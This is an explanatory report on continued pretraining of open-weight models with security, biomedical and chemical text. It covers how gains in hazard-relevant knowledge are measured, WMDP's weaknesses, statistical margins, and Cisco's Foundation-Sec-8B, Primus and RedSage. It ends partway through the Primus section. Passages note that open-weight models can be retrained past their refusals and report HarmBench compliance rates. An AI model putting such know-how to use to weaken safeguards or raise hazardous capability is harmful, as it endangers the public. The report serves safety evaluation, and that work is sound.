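# Continued pretraining of open-weight models on security, biomedical and chemical text, and its effect on hazard-relevant knowledge

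## What continued pretraining does, and how a gain in hazardous knowledge is measured

Continued pretraining adapts a language model to a specialist field, such as computer security, medicine or chemistry. A developer takes a model already trained on a very large amount of general text and resumes the same kind of training on text from that field. The practice depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Cisco's security model Foundation-Sec-8B began as Meta's Llama 3.1, and the medical models Meditron and BioMistral also began as general models. The original is called the parent model and the result is called the adapted model.

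Most of this work has ordinary aims, such as giving security analysts or clinicians an assistant that runs on their own machines. But some specialist knowledge is also hazard-relevant, meaning that it could help someone cause serious harm. Nobody can publish a direct test of this knowledge without publishing the knowledge too, so researchers use proxy tests, the best known of which is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). An adapted model's high score on such a test proves little by itself, since the model it was adapted from may have scored just as high. Researchers therefore need to compare the scores of two models, and the result depends heavily on which two they choose.

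### From base model to adapted model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens and is trained only to predict each one from those before it. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on a smaller body of text, or corpus, that has been selected and often rewritten. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built the models in *Deep Ignorance* this way, with 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of a selected mixture. Fine-tuning comes last and turns the base model into an assistant.

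Continued pretraining usually comes after the base model is trained and before fine-tuning. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) describes the full sequence in detail for a security model of the same name. Its developers started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it further on 11.7 billion tokens of mostly security-related web text and then on a smaller curated collection. They then fine-tuned it on conversations and, last, on preference data, which marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The parent model had already been trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the web text added roughly one token for every 3,000 in the original training. A corpus much larger than a textbook can therefore still be tiny compared with the parent's training data, and some of it may already have been in that data.

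### The training loss and what it can change

Pretraining and continued pretraining minimise the same quantity, the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of the training text, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average, and a token given one in a hundred contributes 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average.

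Continued pretraining uses the same formula, but it trains on different text and starts from the parent model's parameters instead of random ones. It can have several quite different effects.

Continued pretraining can teach a model new facts. When a passage states a fact the parent model has not learned, the model assigns the correct token a low probability, so the loss is high and training changes the model's weights more strongly. Repetition across many documents helps the model retain the fact.

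Continued pretraining can also shift a model's emphasis without adding knowledge. In general text "port" may mean a harbour or a wine, while in a security corpus it nearly always means a network port. Training on that corpus raises the probability of the field's vocabulary and phrasing, so the model's most likely answer more often draws on knowledge the parent model already had. A test score rises whether the model gained knowledge or only shifted emphasis, and we can't tell which happened from the score alone.

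And the model can forget. The loss covers only the text in the new corpus. Nothing in it penalises a change that makes the model worse at poetry or arithmetic, and the same parameters serve all of these. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes general text back into the specialist corpus. If a share $r$ of the tokens is general text, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-r)\,L_{\text{specialist}} + r\,L_{\text{general}}$$

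so that forgetting now has a cost. RedSage's developers used replay, and the model still lost a little. On the average of six general benchmarks, the version with all of the continued pretraining and no fine-tuning scored 69.2% against 70.9% for its parent, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. Forgetting matters for hazard measurement too, since a model that gains facts about a field while losing some general reasoning could end up no more useful to an attacker than before.

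Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. It normally uses the same loss as continued pretraining but counts only the answer tokens. It mainly changes behaviour, teaching the model to answer questions, keep to a format and decline some requests, but it can also teach facts. For RedSage, a language model turned 150 million tokens of curated documents into 266,000 fine-tuning conversations totalling 353 million tokens. The distinction between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is therefore one of text format, and a model can learn the same fact from either.

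Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself. A scoring rule, or a second model trained on human preferences, rates those answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Because this adds no outside text, it mostly strengthens what the model can already produce some of the time. RedSage's last stage used a closely related method that trains directly on pairs of answers, with one preferred over the other.

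In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents at the time of answering and places them in the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on data from which they had filtered text about dual-use biology. This reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, but they still performed well on a 1,000-question test when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer.

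### Four comparisons

Suppose an adapted model scores five points higher than some other model on a hazard test. What that means depends on the other model.

| Compare the adapted model with | What a higher score for the adapted model would show |
|---|---|
| its parent | The added training, taken as a whole, raised the score |
| the parent after the same fine-tuning, without continued pretraining | The specialist text itself contributed |
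| a newer general model | The adapted model offers something that a person could not already download |
| the parent with retrieval | Training gave more than a search tool would have given |

Developers most often compare the specialist model with its parent, but this comparison combines the effects of every training stage. RedSage's largest advertised gain on security tests is 5.59 points over Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuned general model from the same family, and that version of RedSage had gone through both continued pretraining and RedSage's own fine-tuning. To separate the two effects, a developer needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one stage or ingredient to see what it contributed. Here that means giving the parent the same fine-tuning without first training it on the specialist corpus. Without this experiment, a policy could target specialist corpora when the fine-tuning produced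 the gain.

The comparison with a newer general model measures what an adapted model adds to what attackers can already get, more than it measures the effect of the training method. General models improve quickly, so a newer one may outperform an adapted model built on an older parent. Suryanto and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, and Qwen3-8B-Base, released in 2025, on nine sets of security questions. Llama averaged 75.4% and Qwen averaged 80.8%, a gain of 5.4 points from changing the parent, with no added security training. An adapted Llama 3.1 would need to gain more than this on the same tests before it gave an attacker anything that the plain Qwen model did not.

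Researchers least often compare the adapted model with its parent using retrieval, though this comparison may be the most informative about misuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find harmful information, a person can use the tool directly, so a model that depends on it probably offers limited extra help. The same reasoning applies to training on public documents. If the parent model matches the adapted model when given those documents in its prompt, the training has mostly saved the user from having to search for them.

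### When a score difference counts

Even with the right pair of models, a difference in scores can come from how the evaluator ran the test. Language models are sensitive to a prompt's wording and layout, and to whether it includes worked examples. In the RedSage evaluation, base models received five worked examples before each question and fine-tuned models received none. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluators compared the probabilities that a base model gave to the answer options, whereas a fine-tuned model had to write out its answer. Under those conditions, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 80.8% on the nine security sets and its fine-tuned version, Qwen3-8B, averaged 75.7%. That gap of 5.1 points is nearly the size of RedSage's best gain, even though both Qwen models are general models. Scores from the two groups are therefore not comparable, and RedSage's developers compared base models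 only with other base models and fine-tuned models only with other fine-tuned models.

Practice with multiple-choice questions also raises test scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained two finished models on about 99,000 multiple-choice items, after screening out biology research content, and both models gained about 2 points on a biology hazard test. A specialist fine-tuning set with many quiz questions could produce a gain of that size without teaching anything hazardous.

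Then there is chance. A test contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, and another draw would have given another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger imagined pool and derives the error from there. If model A answers a share $p_A$ of $n_A$ questions correctly, and model B a share $p_B$ of $n_B$, the standard error of the difference is

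$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. If that interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference at all.

This version treats the two results as independent. Usually both models answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard, which removes part of the noise. With $\rho$ for the correlation between their scores across questions, the paired standard error is

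$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

For right-or-wrong scoring, the paired error depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that on a test of 1,273 questions, the adapted model alone is right on 6% and its parent alone is right on 3%. The net gain is 3 points with a paired standard error of about 0.8, so the interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 4.6 and excludes zero. Someone who has only the two overall accuracies must use the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error of up to about 2 points, and cannot rule out zero gain. Publishing question-level results would help a lot here, because adapted models and their parents share most of their parameters and probably agree on most questions, but few developers do so.

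Miller also calculates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five, with a 5% rate of false alarms, in an example with graded scores between 0 and 1. With right-or-wrong scoring, accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives about 2,100. Questions that draw on the same passage aren't independent, because a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the true error is larger than the simple formula gives. Miller found it three times as large on one reading-comprehension test.

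Contamination, the overlap between training text and test questions, inflates a score in a way that standard errors do not measure. Subtracting the parent model's score cancels much of the inflation caused by the parent's training data, since the adapted model inherits it. The subtraction does not remove inflation caused by the newly added corpus, which raises only the adapted model's score, so that corpus has to be searched for the test questions and close paraphrases of them. A comparison with a newer general model can understate the adapted model's gain, because WMDP has been public since March 2024 and may be in the training data of general models trained after that date.

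### WMDP and its weaknesses

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the test with a consortium of academics and technical consultants at a cost of over $200,000. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take, and wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related knowledge, or components of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed those that experts flagged as sensitive. Biology and chemistry questions went through another check by two more specialists.

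The paper describes 4,157 questions, but the version that later studies use is smaller. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, give its size as 1,273 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Putting those numbers into the formulas above, for two models that both score around 60%, gives the margins that a difference has to exceed:

| Part of WMDP | Questions | 95% margin, unpaired | 95% margin, paired, correlation 0.5 |
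|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | ±3.8 points | ±2.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±3.0 points | ±2.2 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | ±6.7 points | ±4.8 points |

A reported gain of four points in chemistry is thus weak evidence of anything, while the same gain in cybersecurity would deserve attention.

Li and colleagues have some evidence, from a small sample of two open-weight models, that scores on the public questions reflect the more sensitive knowledge they stand in for. They tested both models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, and when the team applied a method for removing hazardous knowledge, the two scores fell together. The test's developers say that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that one with a high score is not necessarily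 unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence of steps.

The bigger problem is that a model can score well on the biology part without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They then showed three large models only the answer options, without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. On 405 questions, nearly a third of the biology part, all three models were right. They set those aside as guessable and kept the other 868. They also built a version in which the prompt contains no options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately and counts the most probable as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the 1,273 questions.

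Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fine-tuned version of a very common parent model, scores 72.4% on all the biology questions. It scores 64.6% on the 868 questions that pass the guessing filter, and 46.3% when the questions are asked without answer options. Guessing yields 25% in every version. The 46.3% figure comes from a different subset of questions, so the change in format alone does not account for the whole 26-point drop.

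Removing the answer options can change how models rank, because scores don't all fall by the same amount. Tulu 3 8B, another fine-tuned model built on Llama 3.1 8B, by the Allen Institute for AI, scores 2.8 points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the full biology set but 3.5 points above it without the options. Neither gap exceeds its unpaired 95% margin (3.5 and 4.2 points respectively), so neither result distinguishes the two models. A developer who ran only one version and gave no margin of error could have reported a loss or a gain, depending on the version.

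*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 questions sampled from the cybersecurity part to test knowledge that is not dangerous. That is 16%, plus or minus about 6 points, and it rests on a single rating exercise. If the same share holds for the whole part, a model that answered half of these harmless questions correctly before adaptation and all of them afterwards would gain almost 8 points by learning only ordinary computing. Continued pretraining on technical text seems quite likely to raise scores somewhat in this way.

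### Security benchmarks

Developers of security models mostly report results on other tests. The table lists the sizes and contents of those tests, as compiled by Suryanto and colleagues, whose own test is in the last row.

| Test | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench | 5,610 | Threat intelligence: multiple-choice questions, linking a known vulnerability to its type of underlying weakness, rating severity, attributing attacks to groups |
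| CyberMetric | 10,000 | Multiple-choice questions on subjects including network security and penetration testing; 500 of them human-verified |
| SecBench | 47,910 | Multiple-choice and short-answer questions in Chinese and English, on recall and reasoning |
| SECURE | 4,072 | Industrial control systems: vulnerability analysis and judgement of risk |
| SecEval | 2,000 | Multiple-choice questions in nine areas, among them web and application security |
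| CS-Eval | 4,369 | Questions in 42 subcategories, from knowledge to application |
| CyberBench | 80,422 | Language tasks on security text, such as summarising and classifying |
| CyberSecEval | 1,000 | Risks posed by models, such as writing exploits |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,240 | General knowledge and frameworks, offensive skills, command-line and security tools |

Security models are often evaluated on CTI-Bench, CyberMetric, SecBench and SECURE, which mostly test defensive knowledge, such as how to link a vulnerability to a weakness type or rate its severity. Analysts do this work daily. Although attackers need some of this knowledge too, a rise of several points on CTI-Bench is good evidence that a model has become more useful to analysts, but not that it has become more useful to attackers. WMDP's cybersecurity section focuses more on offensive knowledge. In the version that Li and colleagues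 break down by category, about two-thirds of the questions concern finding vulnerabilities and preparing attacks on them.

RedSage-Bench is unusual in reporting offensive skills as a separate category, but it is a poor measure of whether a RedSage model knows more about offensive security in general, because its questions come from documents used to train RedSage. A language model wrote the questions from RedSage-Seed, a curated collection of 28,637 security documents that is also one of RedSage's training corpora. Further automated checks selected 30,000 multiple-choice items, split evenly between knowledge, skills and tools. The developers removed generated fine-tuning examples that closely resembled a test question, but did not apply this check to the documents behind the questions. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of whether training on those documents worked, but it favours RedSage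 over models trained on other documents.

The offensive category also leaves little room to measure a gain. The general model Qwen3-8B already scores 86.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, a far more capable model, scores 91.4% under the same prompting. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error for an unpaired comparison of two scores is only about 1 point. But those questions come from at most 4,032 documents, so many share a source, and the true margin is probably wider.

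### Knowledge, willingness and ability

A model's knowledge of a fact, its willingness to state it, and its ability to act on it can change independently.

Multiple-choice tests are meant to measure knowledge. In the standard WMDP procedure, the evaluator records which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability. The model never has to write a sentence, so a tendency to refuse has little effect on the score. When a test requires a written answer, a refusal usually counts as an error. Making a model more cautious can then lower its score without reducing its knowledge, and training that weakens the caution can raise the score without teaching the model anything. Li and colleagues checked whether models from which they had apparently removed hazardous knowledge still contained the answers without expressing them. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal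 activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

A model's refusal of hazardous requests matters less when its weights are open than when a company hosts it, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further and no provider monitors its use. A high refusal rate is therefore weak reassurance about an adapted model, and the model's knowledge is a more durable measure.

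These tests capture ability least well. O'Brien and colleagues state that the biology part of WMDP does not directly evaluate biological-weapons capability, which may also require interpreting images and using tools over many steps. Security researchers can test ability more directly because a computer system is a cheap and safe practice target. NYU-CTF and CyBench use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Biology and chemistry have no equally cheap equivalent. In those fields a person must still obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and a few more correct answers on a multiple-choice test do not show how much easier that work has become.

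## Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B and its parent, Llama 3.1

Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B in April 2025 as a base model, after continued pretraining on security text and before any fine-tuning. Its parent, Llama 3.1 8B, is also available as a base model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the security text. Few other adapted models allow this. The security text brought a large gain on one defensive task and little or none on most others, and an outside team found almost no gain on questions about offensive skills.

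### From 4 TiB of web pages to 5.1 billion tokens

Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, set out to build a larger corpus than earlier security models had used. Developers who adapt models to other fields often have tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while most security models had fewer than 2 billion. The team ran a web crawler that started from security sites and followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check. They also wrote scrapers for good sources that a general crawler handles badly.

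The crawler gathered over 4 TiB of raw pages, which processing reduced to just under 25 GiB of text, about 0.6% of the original size. Some of the reduction came from removing page markup, but the pipeline also discarded about 90% of the files. The first relevance filter kept any document containing at least one of about 800 security terms, which let in many irrelevant pages. The team therefore trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had labelled as related to security or not. On documents held back from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines the share of selected documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that are selected, and a perfect score is 1.

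The team then removed duplicate paragraphs and personal information. They repeated high-quality text on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (the analysts' term for how known attackers operate) to give it extra weight. The resulting dataset had 5.1 billion tokens. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 billion for the same base model, so the exact size is uncertain.

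Cisco chose not to start from an already cleaned public web corpus such as FineWeb, because the usual cleaning removes a lot of security text. General filters are designed to keep pages that resemble ordinary English prose. FineWeb, for example, keeps a page only if a language detector scores it at least 0.65 for English. A vulnerability record consists largely of product names, version numbers, bits of code and broken sentences, so it can fall below that threshold even though an analyst would consider it excellent. Such text is also hard for language models to predict, which many filters treat as a sign of poor quality.

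Kassianik and colleagues tested the candidate filters on 1,000 random documents from their own data, which a strong language model had labelled for quality and relevance. Some filters discarded pages from CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The team therefore dropped most of the rule-based filters.

If Meta filtered Llama 3.1's training data in a similar way, the data contained less of these catalogues than their availability online would suggest. Further training should then help most on questions about the catalogues themselves, and the scores roughly match this.

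### Cisco's results and an outside retest

Cisco gave each base model five worked examples before every question and averaged each test over ten runs. The table gives Cisco's scores, the margin that a difference between two models has to exceed (calculated from the number of questions, as in the previous section), and the change that Suryanto and colleagues found when they later retested both models on the same sets.

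| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Change, points | 95% margin, unpaired | Change in retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 2,500 | 62.3% | 66.2% | +3.9 | ±2.7 | +1.3 |
| CTIBench, root-cause mapping | 1,000 | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 | ±4.1 | +9.6 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.0 | ±4.5 | +2.4 |
| SecBench, English part | 600 | 73.5% | 72.3% | −1.2 | ±5.0 | −2.9 |
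| MMLU, general knowledge | about 14,000 | 61.7% | 59.3% | −2.4 | ±1.1 | −2.7 |

Both evaluations show the gain on root-cause mapping and the loss on MMLU, a general test that covers subjects from law to physics. The multiple-choice gain on CTIBench shrinks to 1.3 points in the retest, which is within the margin. Scoring method may explain some of that drop, since Cisco read the answer each model generated and Suryanto and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options. Replay is meant to limit the kind of forgetting seen on MMLU, but Cisco built its corpus exclusively from security documents. RedSage, whose corpus included replay, lost only 0.9 points on MMLU, although it had a different parent.

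Cisco's own table gives the root-cause gain as 14.29%. That is a relative figure, the gain divided by the parent's score:

$$\frac{72.0 - 63.0}{63.0} = 0.1429$$

Foundation-Sec-8B answered 9 more questions in every 100 correctly than Llama 3.1. The same 9-point gain would be a relative improvement of 30% for a parent that scored 30%, but only 10% for a parent that scored 90%. Anyone comparing adapted models with different parents therefore has to convert relative improvements to percentage points first.

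The model card, Foundation AI at Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B* (2025), does report gains in points, from 3 to 9 "across security-specific benchmarks". But it lists only the two CTIBench tasks and omits the two security tests in the technical report on which the model did not improve. Across all nine security sets in the retest, Foundation-Sec-8B averages 76.9% against 75.4% for Llama, a gain of 1.5 points. Most of that gain comes from root-cause mapping, and the other eight sets rose by an average of 0.4 points.

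In CTIBench's root-cause mapping task, the model matches a vulnerability to its weakness type from a standard list called CWE. On this one task, Foundation-Sec-8B is level with Llama 3.1 70B, which is about nine times as large and scores 70.9%. The larger model leads by 10.9 points on SecBench, so training on the security corpus did not make up for the smaller size in general.

Memorisation could produce such a gain. The corpus includes vulnerability databases, which often print the weakness type next to the description, and Kassianik and colleagues don't describe searching the corpus for test items. Yang and colleagues at Cisco later provided a partial check by assembling 3,000 similar questions from newer entries, dated 2024 and 2025. The fine-tuned version of Foundation-Sec-8B beats the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 17.3 points on the original questions and by 14.3 on the newer ones. Memorised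 answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. The check doesn't rule them out entirely, because the model's training data runs to 10 April 2025, according to Foundation AI at Cisco, and could include some of the newer entries.

Cisco did not report how Llama 3.1 performs when a search tool supplies the same documents. The closest comparison in its table is SecGemini, a closed Google model that can consult live threat intelligence. Google reported that SecGemini scored 86.1% on root-cause mapping, 14.1 points above Foundation-Sec-8B. But SecGemini is also a stronger reasoning model, so nobody can tell from that score how much the lookup contributed.

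### Offensive questions

None of these tests focuses on offensive knowledge. Kassianik and colleagues considered using CyberSecEval 3, which covers risks such as spear phishing and autonomous attacks, but left it out because they wanted to measure knowledge rather than behaviour. Cisco's reports don't use WMDP either. RedSage-Bench is therefore the best available evidence. It favours RedSage's own models, but gives no obvious advantage to either Llama or Foundation-Sec. The last column compares the fine-tuned "instruct" versions of the same two models.

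| RedSage-Bench category | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Change, points | Qwen3-8B-Base | Change, instruct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security frameworks | 75.26% | 79.10% | +3.84 | 81.94% | +3.80 |
| Offensive skills | 82.78% | 83.68% | +0.90 | 88.23% | +0.01 |
| General knowledge | 77.42% | 76.82% | −0.60 | 83.08% | −1.56 |
| Kali tools | 72.12% | 71.14% | −0.98 | 78.86% | −4.10 |
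| Command-line tools | 77.78% | 76.64% | −1.14 | 85.08% | −3.74 |

The number of questions determines whether a 0.90-point difference on offensive skills is meaningful. Offensive skills is the only category in the skills third of the benchmark, which implies that it has 10,000 questions. The published scores fit this. In the other four categories, every percentage ends in an even digit, because with 5,000 questions each, one question is worth 0.02 points. The offensive skills scores end in both odd and even digits, as they would with 10,000 questions.

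The unpaired standard error of the difference is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.8278 \times 0.1722}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.8368 \times 0.1632}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0053$$

or about 0.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.9 points and includes zero. Question-level results would probably narrow it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the interval becomes roughly 0.2 to 1.6. On the other hand, many of the questions share a source document, which widens the interval again.

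So this is weak evidence that the training raised offensive knowledge at all, and somewhat better evidence against a large rise. Even the wider interval ends below 2 points, although Cisco gave extra weight to text on attackers' methods. However, multiple-choice questions do not measure ability.

The 0.98-point drop on Kali tools, the penetration-testing programs that come with the Kali Linux operating system, is also within the margin of error, which is about 1.8 points with 5,000 questions. The two base models clearly differ only on security frameworks, where the questions are drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, CWE and similar catalogues. This agrees with the root-cause result. Foundation-Sec-8B learned the field's reference catalogues better than its parent had, but there is little sign that it got better at attacking systems.

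Qwen3-8B-Base, which came out the same spring, scores 88.23% on the offensive questions, 5.5 points above Llama 3.1 8B and 4.6 points above Foundation-Sec-8B. Both gaps are far outside the margin. Someone who wanted offensive knowledge from a model of this size would have gained several times more by switching to a newer general model than by switching to the security version of an older one. The ranking reverses on root-cause mapping, where Foundation-Sec-8B scores 75.4% in the retest and Qwen3-8B-Base scores 63.5%. Foundation-Sec-8B did offer a skill at classifying vulnerabilities that was not otherwise available at its size.

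### The instruct and reasoning versions

Base models are awkward to use, and in August 2025 Cisco released a version that can hold a conversation. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team chose not to teach the model new security knowledge during fine-tuning. Earlier research had linked new facts at that stage to more invented answers, and the team found that heavy security fine-tuning made their own benchmarks harder to interpret. They also searched public fine-tuning sets for benchmark questions. Primus-Reasoning, built from CTIBench tasks, was severely contaminated, with exact matches for 83.1% of the root-cause questions.

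Because of this policy, any security knowledge the instruct version has beyond Llama's should come mainly from the 5.1 billion tokens. On the offensive questions it scores 80.91% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 80.90%, a difference of one question in 10,000. On both kinds of tools it scores about 4 points lower, well outside the margin. The base models differ by only about 1 point on those questions, so fine-tuning seems to account for most of the loss. But Meta and Cisco fine-tuned their models differently, so this is not a controlled comparison. Kassianik and colleagues mention one internal experiment that comes closer to one. After fine-tuning to identify ATT&CK techniques in threat reports, Foundation-Sec beat Llama 3.1 8B "by over 10%". They give no scores, and the figure may be relative like the others.

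In January 2026 Cisco followed with a reasoning version, which writes out its working before it answers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the Foundation-Sec-8B base model on about two million worked examples, a little over a quarter of them on security, then applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table compares the reasoning version with three other models under the same testing procedure.

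| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec instruct | Foundation-Sec reasoning | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause mapping | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 54.2% |
| Root-cause mapping, newer entries | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% | 46.4% |
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 60.7% | 65.0% | 69.1% | 64.9% |
| Multi-step threat questions | 33.5% | 36.4% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| CyberMetric, 2,000 questions | 85.1% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 90.3% |
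| SecBench | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| SecEval | 83.2% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 88.6% |

The reasoning version's 22.2-point lead over Llama on root-cause mapping is the largest gain on that task in any of Cisco's reports, and the model slightly outscores GPT-5 there, at 72.8%. But the lead does not measure the effect of the corpus alone, because reinforcement learning added 5.8 points to the fine-tuned model's score on root-cause mapping and 6.0 on the newer entries. Security tasks made up about 40% of the problems in that stage, so practice at the task explains these gains at least as well as new knowledge does. Finding the corpus's share of the 22.2 points would require putting the plain Llama base model through the same two stages, and Yang and colleagues report no such run. The best estimate is still the 9-to-10-point difference between the base models.

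The family's scores on broad tests of security knowledge have hardly changed from Llama 3.1's. The reasoning version is within 2.5 points of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CyberMetric, SecBench and SecEval, and scores lower on two of them. Qwen3-8B outscores the reasoning version on all three, by 3.8 to 11.0 points.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests, using the 400 in HarmBench. The instruct version refused or safely handled 95.0% of them, compared with 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The reasoning version did so for 93.0% with a system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, and 54.3% without one. Whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt, so the higher figure reflects Cisco's recommended set-up more than the weights.

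### A threat-modelling test

Most of these scores come from multiple-choice questions or one well-defined classification task. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy tested the instruct version on a task closer to an engineer's work. They described six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked models to classify each under STRIDE, a standard scheme with six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A threat can belong to several categories, so there are 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer is yes for 14 of them.

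The researchers scored the answers with F1 and reduced the score in proportion to the share of unusable outputs. They varied whether the prompt contained examples and whether it used the model's chat template, the markers that a fine-tuned model expects around a message. They ran each prompt with the model always choosing the most likely next token, and also with sampling, where they combined ten runs.

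| Prompt | Llama, likeliest token | Foundation-Sec, likeliest token | Llama, sampled | Foundation-Sec, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, template | 53.9% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| No examples, no template | 48.8% | 48.0% | 43.4% | 48.0% |
| Examples, template | 55.6% | 62.9% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Examples, no template | 68.8% | 49.0% | 64.7% | 37.8% |

Foundation-Sec is ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in the other four. Its worst result, 37.8%, is mostly due to formatting problems. About 42% of its outputs in that condition were unusable, and its score before the penalty was 64.9%, about the same as Llama's. With the template, as people would normally run these models, it leads in three of four comparisons.

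The largest of those leads, 7.3 points, comes from only three more correct decisions out of 36 (23 instead of 20). Ticking every category for every threat would score 56.0%, more than either model scored without examples. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that domain adaptation alone is not enough for this task, and suggest that a general model may already have absorbed so much security text that more of it brings diminishing returns. Their data are consistent with that, but 36 decisions are too few to rule out a gain or loss of the size that Cisco's larger tests found.

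## Primus and RedSage, two openly published security corpora

Trend Micro, a security company, published the Primus corpus in 2025, and researchers at Khalifa University and the universities of Bonn and Milan published RedSage in January 2026. Outsiders can search either corpus for test questions or retrain a model on part of it. They can't do this with the text behind Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco never published. Both teams also trained separate models on their web text and on their hand-picked sources, so we can compare what each kind of text contributed. Most of the difference is on one defensive task, root-cause mapping. Continued pretraining on either corpus did not improve scores on offensive questions by more than the margin of error.

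### How Trend Micro built Primus

*PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a curated set of 191 million tokens called Primus-Seed. Just over half of it is short records of software vulnerabilities, and another third comes from security companies' websites. The rest includes news, books, Wikipedia articles and MITRE's catalogues. Some scraped pages were badly formatted, so the team had language models rewrite them as blog posts, textbook passages or questions and answers.

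The Primus team then trained a small classifier to tell Primus-Seed text from random pages in FineWeb, a cleaned public web crawl, and ran it over the whole crawl to find more security text. They set a low cut-off, below which fewer than half of the sampled pages were about security. This gave 15.3 billion tokens, or 2.57 billion after removing duplicates. A strict cut-off would have left only 0.23 billion, so estimates of how much security text is on the web depend heavily on the cut-off.

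Unlike Cisco, Yu and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Continued pretraining produced Llama-Primus-Base, which tended to continue a text instead of following instructions. To fix this, they fine-tuned it on 835 examples and then combined its parameters with those of the original Llama to produce a merged model, Llama-Primus-Merged.

### What the 15.88% refers to

Yu and colleagues report that training on both corpora gave "a 15.88% improvement in the aggregate score". This is a relative figure, and the aggregate itself is unusual. They added up the results of seven tests, six of which give a score between 0 and 1. The seventh asks the model to rate a vulnerability's severity on a scale from 0 to 10, and its result is the average error, so they subtracted it. Llama's six scores sum to 3.5650 and its error is 1.2712, which leaves 2.2938. The same sum for Llama-Primus-Base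 is 2.6581, so

$$\frac{2.6581 - 2.2938}{2.2938} = 0.1588$$

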